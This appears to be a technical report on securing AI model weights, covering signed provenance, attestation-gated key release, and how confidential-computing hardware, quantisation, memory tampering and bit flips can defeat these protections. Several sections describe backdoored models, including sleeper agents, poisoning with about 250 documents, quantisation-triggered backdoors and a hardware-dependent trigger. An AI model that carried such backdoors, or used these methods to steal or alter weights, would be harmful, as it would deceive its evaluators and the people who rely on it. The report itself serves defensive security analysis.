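| Property | Model 7c1e scored 91 per cent on this test | Run the test again |

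Provenance is difficult to check because retraining the model would be expensive and might be inconclusive. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that the same code and data can produce different weights each time.

The Coalition lets recipients decide whose statements to trust. A recipient who trusts the signer and finds the signature valid can believe the claim, and a signer caught lying loses that trust. Like customs penalties, the threat of losing trust deters lying only if lies are likely enough to be discovered. A second auditor could expose a false test score by repeating the test, but a false account of training might go undetected for years.

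In-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people produce software, supplies a common format for signed statements. Each statement lists the files it describes, with their hashes, followed by a claim about them. The signature covers both parts, so nobody can attach a good test result to another model without invalidating the signature.

The Coalition recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also sees value in signing again at publication. If the two hashes differ, the developer should be able to produce a statement covering whatever changed the files in between.

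*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes software that would check these statements before admitting a model to a company's systems. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that comes without a signer's identity and in a format that can run code as it loads. The software quarantines the model and lists the missing evidence. Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how often it would also quarantine harmless models.

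### A chain from training data to answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking signed statements from the training data to each answer a model gives. The paper is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It has no formal standing there, and its stated expiry date was 2 October 2026.

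The chain has up to five links:

1. A training-data statement contains the root of a hash tree covering every document.
2. A weights statement contains the model's hash and the hash of the training-data statement.
3. If someone quantises the model, another statement connects the new files to the old ones.
4. A deployment statement connects the weights to a particular installation, its hardware report and a key for signing answers.
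5. The installation signs each answer together with a hash of the user's question.

Someone who doubts an answer can trace the signatures back to the training data, but each link is only as reliable as its signer. For example, a signature on the draft's sample training-data statement would not prove that all the documents are licensed or that screening for poisoned data flagged none of them.

A dishonest host could also load a different model and keep signing answers with the same key. The hardware report is meant to guard against this, so this link depends on how good that report is. The weights statement covers only the weights, so it would remain valid under an attack like the one Arif and colleagues demonstrated, which used altered settings and wrapper code.

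The draft's choice of signature is a more immediate problem. Every link uses ECDSA with the P-256 curve, which Schneier's source described as broken. Sharif acknowledges that ECDSA cannot withstand quantum computers and leaves post-quantum methods to a later version.

### Auditing one model and deploying another

Aguirre and Millet describe a simple way to abuse an audit. After an auditor correctly certifies a model, the company deploys a different one, and its customers have no way to tell.

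Suppose the auditor tested a model with the hash 7c1e and the company deployed one with the hash 90af. If the audit report gives only the model's name, the company can use that name for any files. But if the auditor signed a statement that includes the hash, anyone who compares it with the host's receipt for 90af can see that the auditor tested different files.

A more careful cheat would deliver 7c1e to the host, get a matching receipt, and then load 90af. All the custody records would agree. Catching this requires evidence from the running machine or tests of the model's answers.

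The auditor may not have had the files. Someone who tests a model over a network sees only its answers and has to trust the hash the company reports. In an honest statement, the auditor would then say which service they tested and when, and attribute the hash to the company.

Many mismatches will have innocent causes. A developer might retrain a model slightly to fix a fault, which changes the hash, so the audit statement no longer applies. The new model may be just as safe, but someone has to test it again or sign a statement explaining why the old result still holds. Keeping the old name and audit report is easier, and customers would not know that the model had changed.

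### Flaws that were there before the seal

An auditor can also test the right model and miss what is wrong with it. Aguirre and Millet cite *Sleeper Agents*, an Anthropic paper in which researchers trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly later. A developer could sign such a model without knowing about the hidden behaviour. The signature would be valid, and the auditor would accurately report that the model passed its test, even though the model was compromised.

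The software that Tan and colleagues propose would treat missing evidence about a model's origins as a reason to quarantine it. This rule would not catch a backdoor in a model from a trusted developer with thorough documentation.

Attackers may need very little access to the training data. Sharif cites research finding that about 250 poisoned documents can compromise language models regardless of size. The draft's sample training set has 15 million documents, so 250 would be one in 60,000. An auditor who read 1,000 documents at random would have less than a 2 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to read about 180,000, and would still have to recognise that a document was poisoned.

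Signed records of the training data are more useful once someone has found the bad documents. A developer can use the hash tree to prove that a document was in the training set, which helps hosts identify the models to withdraw, much as serial numbers help a manufacturer identify products to recall. Proving that a document was absent is harder, because with an ordinary hash tree someone has to check the full list.

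### Verifying the training itself

Researchers have tried to use technical evidence, rather than the developer's word, to establish how a model was trained. Aguirre and Millet's 2024 prototype, AICert, used a security chip found in most servers. The chip recorded hashes of the machine's software as it started up, then tied the training data and procedure to the finished weights. The prototype handled only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and did not check for poisoned data.

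*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) moves the training onto a neutral platform. Developers upload their data, a starting model and settings, and the platform trains the model and signs an in-toto record of the inputs and outputs. In the paper's tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to every kind of file it recorded, with negligible slowdown.

The record is trustworthy because developers cannot run their own code on the platform, but that restriction would also make a frontier developer unlikely to use it. The prototype supports only simple prediction tasks on tables and images, and Vandendriessche and colleagues say it is not ready for production. A frontier developer would also have to give its data and new weights to the platform's operator, which would create another custody problem.

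The most ambitious proposal relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data in it. Existing systems can handle AI models of up to about 13 billion parameters, and they prove single uses of a model or small steps of fine-tuning. At that size, the fastest system takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through the model, and a frontier training run involves millions of passes.

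Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a paper from June 2026, suggest proving only the steps that an auditor chooses to challenge:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the model's design.
2. During training, the developer's software publishes hashes of intermediate results. A separate device hashes the traffic between machines, which makes it harder to invent a run that never happened.
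3. The auditor picks a step. The developer reruns it and proves that the calculation fits the published hashes.

They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that would pay for making the GPUs produce exactly the same result every time, which they don't normally do. The developer would also have to store the weights from recent steps. Each copy would take up 810 GB, so keeping 100 steps would require 81 TB and create 100 more copies that could be stolen.

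Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029. They list 13 unsolved problems, and their cost figures are projections because nobody has built the system. The design does not yet cover training spread across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word and are common among frontier models. It also leaves out reinforcement learning after the main training run, so a developer could add a backdoor at that stage without invalidating any proof. They estimate that designing special chips for verification instead would take six to ten years.

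Random challenges, like spot checks on a file, can miss a small change. A developer who swapped in different weights between two steps might leave only one false step in a run of a million. An auditor who challenged 1,000 steps at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of picking it, so the system would also need a check that covers every step.

Even a complete proof would show only that a particular procedure and set of data produced the weights. If the data contained those 250 poisoned documents, the proof would be valid and the model would still have the backdoor.

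## Releasing the decryption key only to an approved machine

A thief can copy a weight file without changing it, so a developer cannot use hashes, signatures or custody logs to find out who else has read the weights. The developer has to make copies useless in advance by encrypting the files and controlling who gets the decryption key.

### Guarding 32 bytes instead of 2 TB

A developer who encrypts 2 TB of weights with a 256-bit key can let almost anyone store or carry the encrypted files, since nobody can read them without the key. The key is only 32 bytes long, so it is much easier to lock away than the weights, but also much easier to steal. An employee could copy it onto paper, and a thief who already had the encrypted files would need only that copy to decrypt them.

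Once the host decrypts the weights on an ordinary server, the server's administrators can read them in memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project, calls this the "infrastructure trust gap". Standard cloud security protects the weights from outsiders but not from privileged administrators or the provider's hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines.

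Trusted execution environments are meant to close this gap. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) lists two properties such an environment should have besides remote attestation: software outside it cannot read or change the program inside, and the processor encrypts the program's memory. On servers, the protected program is now often a whole virtual machine, as with Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA has a similar mode for its GPUs.

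The processor encrypts memory with a temporary key. But machines in a data centre start and stop all the time, as *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* from the vendor Confidential AI explains, so any long-lived key has to be kept outside them. A key broker holds this key and releases it only to a machine whose attestation meets set conditions. DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, writes in its slides that "Attestation gates the key, not the model". The encrypted files can arrive weeks early by any route, but the host cannot read them until the broker approves a machine.

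### One release, step by step

Suppose a host has received the encrypted files and starts a protected virtual machine containing the software that will run the model.

1. **Challenge.** The virtual machine asks the broker for the key, and the broker replies with a random number that it will accept only once. The attestation report must include this number, so the host cannot reuse a report it recorded last month, before it changed the software.
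2. **Measurement.** The processor hashes the software as the virtual machine starts. The broker will compare this measurement with a list of approved ones, which rules out a modified program that saves a copy of the decrypted weights to disk.
3. **Signed reports.** The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement and the temporary public key. Its signing key is supposed to stay in the hardware, so ordinary software cannot imitate it. The broker may also require a signed report from the GPU. Otherwise, a protected processor could pass the decrypted weights to an unprotected GPU.
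4. **Certificates and revocation.** The broker follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to the chip maker's root key, which rules out a fake processor. It also checks whether anyone has revoked the certificates. This rules out machines that somebody has already reported as compromised, but no others.
5. **Delivery.** The broker encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key from the report. Only the virtual machine holds the matching private key, so someone who relayed its report from another computer would receive a key they could not read.

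In Duddu and He's notation, a basic attestation is

*σ* = Sign(Hash(*code*), *n*),

where *n* is the challenge and the processor signs with its hidden key. Key release adds the temporary public key, *p*, to the signed contents:

*σ* = Sign(Hash(*code*), *n*, *p*).

Including *p* ties the report to one virtual machine, but designers have found such ties hard to get right. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption used for web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing a client one machine's report while connecting the client to another machine. Affected products included the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

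*TEE Anchor* is less pessimistic, arguing that when the report includes the server's certificate, a relay works only if a private key has leaked from the protected machine. Releasing the decryption key with *p* in the report similarly depends on a private key staying inside the protected machine.

Before approving a measurement, the developer has to review the host's software, because the measurement identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the broker will still release the key to it. The developer has to repeat the review whenever an update changes the measurement. The measurement also covers only the software at launch, not later changes in memory.

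### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open standard for this kind of release, called the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on infrastructure they control. A contract can forbid these customers from copying the weights, but the developer has no technical way to enforce the ban. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said that existing products protect the customer from the model, whereas the new standard "protects the model from the customer".

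The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present. The developer and a custodian who runs the key broker both sign it. Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the broker must already know which manifest to apply. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, a requester could write and sign a lenient one. Developers can also link the manifest to an OpenSSF model signature, so that the key release and the signed files refer to the same weights.

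A developer who distrusts the host should run the broker or appoint someone independent to run it, because a host acting as custodian would hold the key that the custodian is supposed to keep from it.

The broker's approval also expires. The virtual machine must renew it on a schedule or stop serving the model and erase the key. This lets the developer withdraw a model, but only if the software follows the rules. Siddique warns that a change of status in the Python code does not prove that a production machine has erased its memory. An expired approval also would not affect a decrypted copy that somebody had already moved elsewhere.

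The vendor, OPAQUE, says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files.

The public test suite is easier to check but covers less. It has 91 tests at four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10). They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. The reference software passes all 91, but the tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU reports. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not independent certification.

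The public demonstration is simpler still, running the broker and the virtual machine's side of the exchange in a single ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This is useful evidence that the release rule works as written, but the demonstration involves neither protected hardware nor weights, so it does not show that the hardware keeps the weights secret. A developer would still need to test the whole exchange on the machines that will run the model, particularly the GPU checks that the public tests leave out.

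### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

Every step of the release depends on the processor protecting secret data and producing accurate reports. Researchers have recently shown several ways to break that assumption.

In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company announced an attack on servers with current DDR5 memory. The team placed a device between the processor and a memory module to watch the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processors the team studied encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. By matching repeated patterns, the team recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine that had every security update. With that key they could sign a false report about any software.

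The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation check using a report from a different computer, while their own workload ran unprotected. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine.

The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

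Intel's older chips for personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but they could protect only 512 MB, far too little for a frontier model. Intel weakened the encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB, so the weakness is partly a tradeoff for being able to protect large models at all.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found an attack that does not require reading the memory traffic. They made some of the processor's writes to memory disappear, so the processor later read old data as if it were new. Memory encryption on these servers hides data but does not show whether the data are current. The team's device uses $159 worth of parts, excluding labour. An attacker can install it in minutes during a single visit, then do everything else in software.

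On Intel machines, De Meulemeester and colleagues gave a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. The processor signed the false measurement, so they did not need to steal a signing key. In TDX's default memory mode, they could also switch another customer's virtual machine into debugging mode, and each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success. They then read its memory and restored the original settings, and its attestation looked the same as before. An attacker who did this to a machine running a frontier model could steal the key to the weights, and the machine would probably keep renewing its approval. The device can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers.

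Other attacks on AMD processors need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes one in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. In *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. A host's administrators could in principle carry out either attack.

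Chip makers can fix some flaws of this kind with new firmware, the low-level software that runs on the chip. AMD designed its attestation keys so that old, vulnerable firmware could not be mistaken for new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, which the processor hashes repeatedly before giving the result to the firmware. Newer versions receive a value hashed fewer times. For one layer of firmware, version 20 would get a seed hashed 235 times and version 21 a seed hashed 234 times. Hashing version 21's value once more produces version 20's value, but reversing the hash is infeasible, so an attacker who broke into version 20 couldn't sign as version 21.

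This protection fails if an attacker obtains the root seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) obtained it using software alone on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a known flaw and exploited the flaw to extract the seed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version.

### How the chip makers replied

Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD gave the same reason in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning any mitigations. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption on current processors.

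The makers have a fair point, since their technical documents had already excluded physical attackers. But many customers use confidential computing to protect themselves from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines, so the exclusion leaves out one of the attackers they worry about most.

AMD's answer to Shen and Qin is harder to defend. An internal expert saw no need for action because the attack starts from a flaw AMD had already disclosed. But AMD had introduced versioned keys so that flaws in old firmware would not endanger machines running new firmware, and Shen and Qin showed that on Milan processors such flaws still do. Until AMD has a better answer, a careful developer would tell the broker to refuse Milan processors, whatever firmware version they report.

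Outside experts suspect that the cryptographic flaws Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect methods including ECDSA, which AMD's processors use to sign attestation reports. If the flaws affect the version AMD uses, an attacker might forge reports without breaking into any hardware. A developer can re-sign a manifest with a newer method in minutes, but would have to wait for the chip maker to change how a processor signs.

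### When the host is the suspect

Suppose a dishonest host has extracted the attestation key from one of its processors. The host asks the broker for the weights' decryption key and receives a fresh challenge. It then writes its own report, containing the challenge, the approved measurement and a public key it created, and signs the report with the extracted key. The signature traces back to the chip maker, and nobody has revoked the certificate, because nobody else knows about the theft. The broker therefore encrypts the decryption key with the host's public key, and the host decrypts the weights on an ordinary server and copies them.

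Every check has succeeded, but as Pogorelec points out, no one can tell from a valid signature whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it. An anti-evidence seal erases its secret when someone opens it, whereas these attacks read the secret while the processor keeps running normally.

An outsider could do the same with a server bought for the purpose, because ordinary attestation shows which software a machine is running but not where the machine is. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation running a data centre sign a certificate for each of its processors, containing the processor's unique identifier. The broker then checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches one of these certificates. A stolen attestation key remains tied to the processor it came from, so a key from a server outside the data centre will not match. The extra check takes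 about 5 milliseconds.

Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own processors. AMD's is in principle only for cloud providers, while Intel expects any owner to be able to use its version. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, instead keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. Its members may visit a machine, and they decide by majority vote whether to add it to the register.

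These schemes work well against outsiders but offer much less protection when the host itself is under suspicion. *TEE Anchor* assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the listed machines, but a dishonest host can reach all of them and could extract a key from a processor that it had truthfully certified. Proof of Cloud's witnesses make it harder to lie about where a machine is, but they will not see a technician open the server months after their visit.

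Chuang and colleagues therefore advise users to check that they trust their cloud provider. This advice is awkward for a developer that wanted attestation because it did not fully trust the provider. Attested release is still useful because, on processors without known software flaws, it stops an administrator with only remote access from taking the weights, and it forces a dishonest host to involve someone who can open a server. More people could then reveal the theft, and opening the server could perhaps leave a broken seal or camera footage as evidence. But attested release does not protect the weights from a host whose management has decided to take them.

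Dividing control between two parties would help protect against the attacks by Chuang and colleagues and by De Meulemeester and colleagues, which require both physical access and control of the server's software. When AWS runs Claude in a customer's data centre, the customer controls the building and AWS controls the servers. If those servers used protected virtual machines, neither party could easily carry out such an attack alone. Dividing control would not help against software-only attacks, which AWS could run by itself, or against tampering with the server before delivery, a risk that De Meulemeester and colleagues also raise.

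### Encryption that reveals copying

In theory, quantum physics could make the theft of data as noticeable as the theft of freight. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, and trying generally disturbs the original. In "Uncloneable Encryption" (2002), the physicist Daniel Gottesman showed how to use this to protect an ordinary message. The sender encodes the message in quantum particles, using a secret key shared with the recipient, who tests the particles on arrival. If they pass, an eavesdropper almost certainly kept too little information to read the message, even if the key leaks later. A thief could still take the particles themselves, but the recipient would notice that they were missing.

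This would stop a thief from copying encrypted weights and waiting for the key. "Uncloneable Quantum Encryption via Oracles" (Broadbent and Lord, 2020) studies a stricter test, in which a thief tries to split one encrypted message between two accomplices so that both can read it once they learn the key. "Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion" (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes how a recipient could prove that it had deleted an encrypted message without keeping a readable copy, which an auditor's signed log entry cannot prove.

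Terabyte files are far too large for these methods at present. A 2 TB model contains 16 trillion bits, and each bit would take at least about one particle to encode. At a million particles a second, with no losses, the transfer would take 185 days. If the host wanted to store the particles before decoding them, it would also need a quantum memory vastly larger than any that exists.

A developer could more plausibly send just the 32-byte key in this way. The recipient could then detect an attempt to copy the key in transit, although anyone could still copy the encrypted files. In either case, the quantum protection ends when the host decodes what it has received, because the host then holds ordinary data that it can copy without leaving a trace.

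## Changes to the weights after delivery

After an approved machine decrypts the weights and matches them against the developer's manifest, the host usually changes them. A large model often can't run without these changes, but the files the host then loads no longer match the hashes the developer signed.

### Why the delivered file is seldom what runs

If each chip has 80 GB free for weights, the host has to split a 2 TB model across at least 25 chips, and no chip holds data whose hash matches that of a delivered file.

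The host may also have to rearrange the weights, because chips and software differ in how they order and name them. An AWS guide to running models on its Trainium chips tells programmers to open the original file and check where every group of weights belongs. It warns that a reasonable-looking default setting can hide that the programmer left out something the model needs.

Many hosts then quantise the model to save memory. *AGENTQ* (2026), a study of attacks on quantised AI agents, notes that common tools now let users do this by setting a single option.

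A host or customer may add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular job. Some software keeps the adapter separate, and some merges it into the model. Sanctum, a small project for running models on Apple computers, converts 4-bit weights back to higher precision, merges in the adapter and quantises the result again. The weights it then runs match neither the delivered model nor the adapter.

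An inspector can undo splitting and rearranging by putting the numbers back in their original order, and the old hash will then match again. Quantisation, however, is irreversible because rounding discards information.

### Four weights, rounded

Suppose a file holds four weights of 16 bits each, and the host wants to store them in 8 bits. The usual formula, as given by Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, is

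*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w*/*s*),

where *w* is the original weight, *s* is a step size and *ŵ* is the weight the model uses afterwards. The new file needs only the rounded whole numbers and the step size. With a step of 0.01, the four weights become:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Stored number | Weight the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.123 | 12.3 | 12 | 0.12 |
| −0.057 | −5.7 | −6 | −0.06 |
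| 0.031 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.269 | 26.9 | 27 | 0.27 |

Eight bytes have become four, plus a few for the step size. No weight has moved by more than half a step, or 0.005, so the model will probably behave much as before. But the new hash is unrelated to the old one, and a hash tree doesn't help because every piece of the file has changed.

Different originals can also round to the same result. The weights 0.118, −0.062, 0.027 and 0.274 would give the same stored numbers: 12, −6, 3 and 27. Two models with different hashes can therefore have the same hash after quantisation.

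### Three ways to seal the model again

A converted model needs a record linking its new hash to the old one, like the entry customs officers make in a TIR carnet when they replace a seal. There are three ways to produce the record.

The developer can make and sign every converted version itself. This is the simplest arrangement for the host, which only has to check a signature, and it lets the developer test exactly what will run. However, it takes more labour and storage, because three makes of chip and three levels of precision would mean nine versions of each model, and the developer would have to revise some of them whenever a host changed its software. With nine validly signed versions in circulation, a host that accepted any valid signature could also load one meant for different hardware, or a heavily quantised one in place of the version the customer paid for.

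Alternatively, the host can convert the model by a fixed procedure that others can repeat. The developer and host agree on the program, its version and its settings, and anyone with the original weights can run the conversion again and compare hashes. Simple rounding is easy to repeat. Some methods are harder to repeat because they choose their step sizes by running sample text through the model, and chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. A single weight rounded differently changes the hash. A larger weakness is that only people allowed to hold the weights can repeat the conversion, which rules out nearly all customers. If the developer never does so, everyone has to trust the host.

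Sharif's draft standard provides for a signed record of each conversion. The record includes the hashes of the original model, the converted model and the conversion program, along with the largest and average error in each layer. Under the draft, verifiers should reject a model whose errors exceed a set limit. This check could expose a host that had swapped in a different model, provided the signer had calculated the errors honestly.

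The third option is to convert the model inside an attested machine. A key broker releases the decryption key to a protected machine running an approved conversion program, and the machine signs a record of the program, the input hash and the output hash. The vendor Tinfoil (2026) proposes a similar "verifiable clean room" for audits. Two parties who don't trust each other run a program they have agreed on, each keeps its inputs private, and both get proof of what ran. The same arrangement could let a customer merge a confidential adapter into a model without showing the adapter to the developer.

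Attested conversion needs protected machines with enough memory for the job, and someone has to review the program again after each update. The hardware is the weak point, because a host that extracted an attestation key, as Chuang and colleagues did, could sign a record of a conversion that never happened.

Signing every version is probably the most practical choice for a closed model with a few large hosts. Anthropic already has to optimise Claude separately for three makes of chip, so it must do much of the work anyway. Attested conversion is better for customers with their own adapters, since the developer cannot prepare their versions in advance.

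### Models that change when someone quantises them

All three methods can show that a host converted the model faithfully, but not that the converted model behaves like the original. Researchers have deliberately built models that behave differently after conversion.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) described an attacker who retrains a model so that it works normally until a user quantises it. The attacker could make the quantised model useless or give it a backdoor. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), by Egashira and colleagues, extended the idea to large language models. A publisher could release a model that does well on benchmarks and safety tests at full precision, and the harmful behaviour would appear only after a user quantised the model on their own machine.

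This is possible because different models can become identical when rounded, as the two sets of four weights do in the rounding example. An attacker can therefore look for a well-behaved original that rounds to a badly behaved model. Each weight can change only slightly and still round to the same value, but a model has billions of weights, and many small changes can together alter its behavior.

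Dardini and colleagues tested the effect of quantisation on two translation models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, using military messages in English and Ukrainian. At 16 bits, the models never swapped friends and enemies in the tests. After quantisation, the worst model swapped them up to 85.02 per cent of the time.

That figure is a best case for the attacker. The messages were synthetic, and Dardini and colleagues acknowledge that their regular wording may have made the corruption easier to learn. The attack also survived some quantisation methods better than others, and the number of bits alone did not predict how well. An outsider who publishes a model has to guess which method its users will choose, but an insider at a developer or host would know.

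Sharif's draft quotes a success rate of 88.7 per cent for attacks of this kind. The number matches a result in *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of a popular family of formats called GGUF, but that result is only the increase, in percentage points, in how often a model wrote insecure code once quantised. In another scenario, where the attack made the model refuse harmless requests, the increase was 30.1 points.

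The error limits in Sharif's record would probably miss these attacks. The attacker's original has to round to the chosen weights, so no weight moves by more than half a step, as in an honest conversion. The average error might be slightly high if many weights were near the edge of their range, but an auditor would need to know what was normal for that model to notice.

Testing the quantised model is a much better defence. In the translation experiments, the errors appeared in ordinary messages without a secret trigger. If a model gets 85 per cent of the relevant sentences wrong, an auditor who tries three of them has more than a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. But the auditor has to try relevant sentences, because the attacker aims to keep the general quality of the translations intact. An attacker could also combine quantisation with a secret trigger, and then a few test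 sentences would probably reveal nothing.

Researchers are also working on repairs, including *ReQOR* (2026), a method for removing such backdoors from language models. For now, an auditor who has tested only the 16-bit version should say so, because a customer who receives the 8-bit version cannot assume the results still apply.

### Tampering with weights in memory

A host may check the weights when it loads them and then keep them in memory for weeks. Attestation does little to cover that period because, according to NVIDIA, it typically happens once, at start-up.

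In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published research, done with NVIDIA, on what an attacker could do to model weights after delivery. The research assumes the attacker already controls a privileged part of the server. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists such parts, including firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

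In *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights and raised the probability it gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack can take less than a minute, and the user sees nothing unusual.

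Checks at loading miss this because they finish before it happens. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the files the host verified and the model producing answers. According to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), traditional security controls could also miss the compromise.

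Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware and hardware, so it has an interest in the problem. But two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings, and NVIDIA did not dispute that the attacks work. The company's spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block them.

The privileged access that the attack assumes would be hard for an outsider to get. Someone who controls a server's operating system could also rewrite the model's answers on their way to the user. But if a developer is worried about its own host, the host already has that access.

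Protected virtual machines are the obvious way to guard the weights against changes after delivery. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), they block access by both the host's software and attached devices, so an attacker in the host's operating system would need one of the hardware attacks that researchers have found.

Isolation doesn't protect the weights from malicious code that is already inside. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrates this in work done at Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. A malicious software library, added to a program running a small language model, changed some of the weights directly in GPU memory. The model then gave a fundamentally different answer to the same question. The file on disk stayed the same, so hashing it again would not have revealed the change. The attack also left nothing to detect for security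 tools that watch for opened files, new processes and network traffic.

The demonstration used a toy model with a handful of questions and answers, so it gives little evidence of how well such edits would work on a frontier model. The attack route is realistic, however. In March and April 2026, attackers compromised two widely used Python packages, LiteLLM and Lightning, to steal credentials. If an attested machine's measurement covered every library, a key broker would refuse a machine with an altered library, but it would still approve a machine whose reviewers had accepted the compromised version.

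### Induced memory errors

An attacker can sometimes change the weights without permission to write to them. In many memory chips, repeatedly reading one area can disturb the electrical charge next to it and flip bits there, an effect called Rowhammer.

In 2025 researchers announced GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in the memory of NVIDIA's A6000 graphics cards. It assumes that the attacker can run a program on the same GPU as the victim, as customers who share a GPU might. According to Eclypsium, the flipped bits could cut a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A single flip can do a lot of damage because it can greatly change a stored number. In one common 16-bit format, changing one bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

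A hash check at loading would miss this, but users would notice because the model would stop working. *ROBBIN* (Fei, 2026) describes a subtler attack that flips bits to plant a backdoor. The attack succeeded close to 90 per cent of the time on images containing the trigger, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83 per cent. A routine accuracy test might therefore show little wrong.

These tests used two small image-recognition models and three ordinary DDR4 memory chips, not GPU memory. For each chip, the attacker also had to find out beforehand which bits would flip. The method may not work on a trillion-parameter model spread across dozens of GPUs, where an attacker would first have to get near the right weights.

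Error-correcting memory is the standard defence against flipped bits, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on after the GPUHammer attack. It stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit, but it may fail to repair several flips close together.

### The same weights on different chips

Unaltered weights can behave differently on different machines. For *Weight2Shell* (November 2026), researchers at the security firm CertiK connected Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and typed "hello Mr Andersen". Codex opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but replied with a polite greeting when it ran on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The weight files on the two machines had the same SHA-256 hash, and nothing in the model's code checked which device it was running on.

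The cause was a difference in arithmetic. CertiK's researchers took 4,096 numbers of size 2⁻¹³⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁰, and had each machine double them. The A100 doubled them all correctly, while the Mac returned zero every time. Differences this small normally have no visible effect, but CertiK trained the model so that they determined whether a hidden behaviour appeared.

Opening a calculator is harmless, but Codex had permission to run commands, so the model could have triggered a harmful one instead. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the technique can also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

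The attacker in this case only needs to prepare the weights before anyone signs them, and doesn't need access to the host. Every check described so far would still pass. The hashes would match, the signature would be valid, the custody records would be complete, and an attested machine would correctly report that it had loaded the right files.

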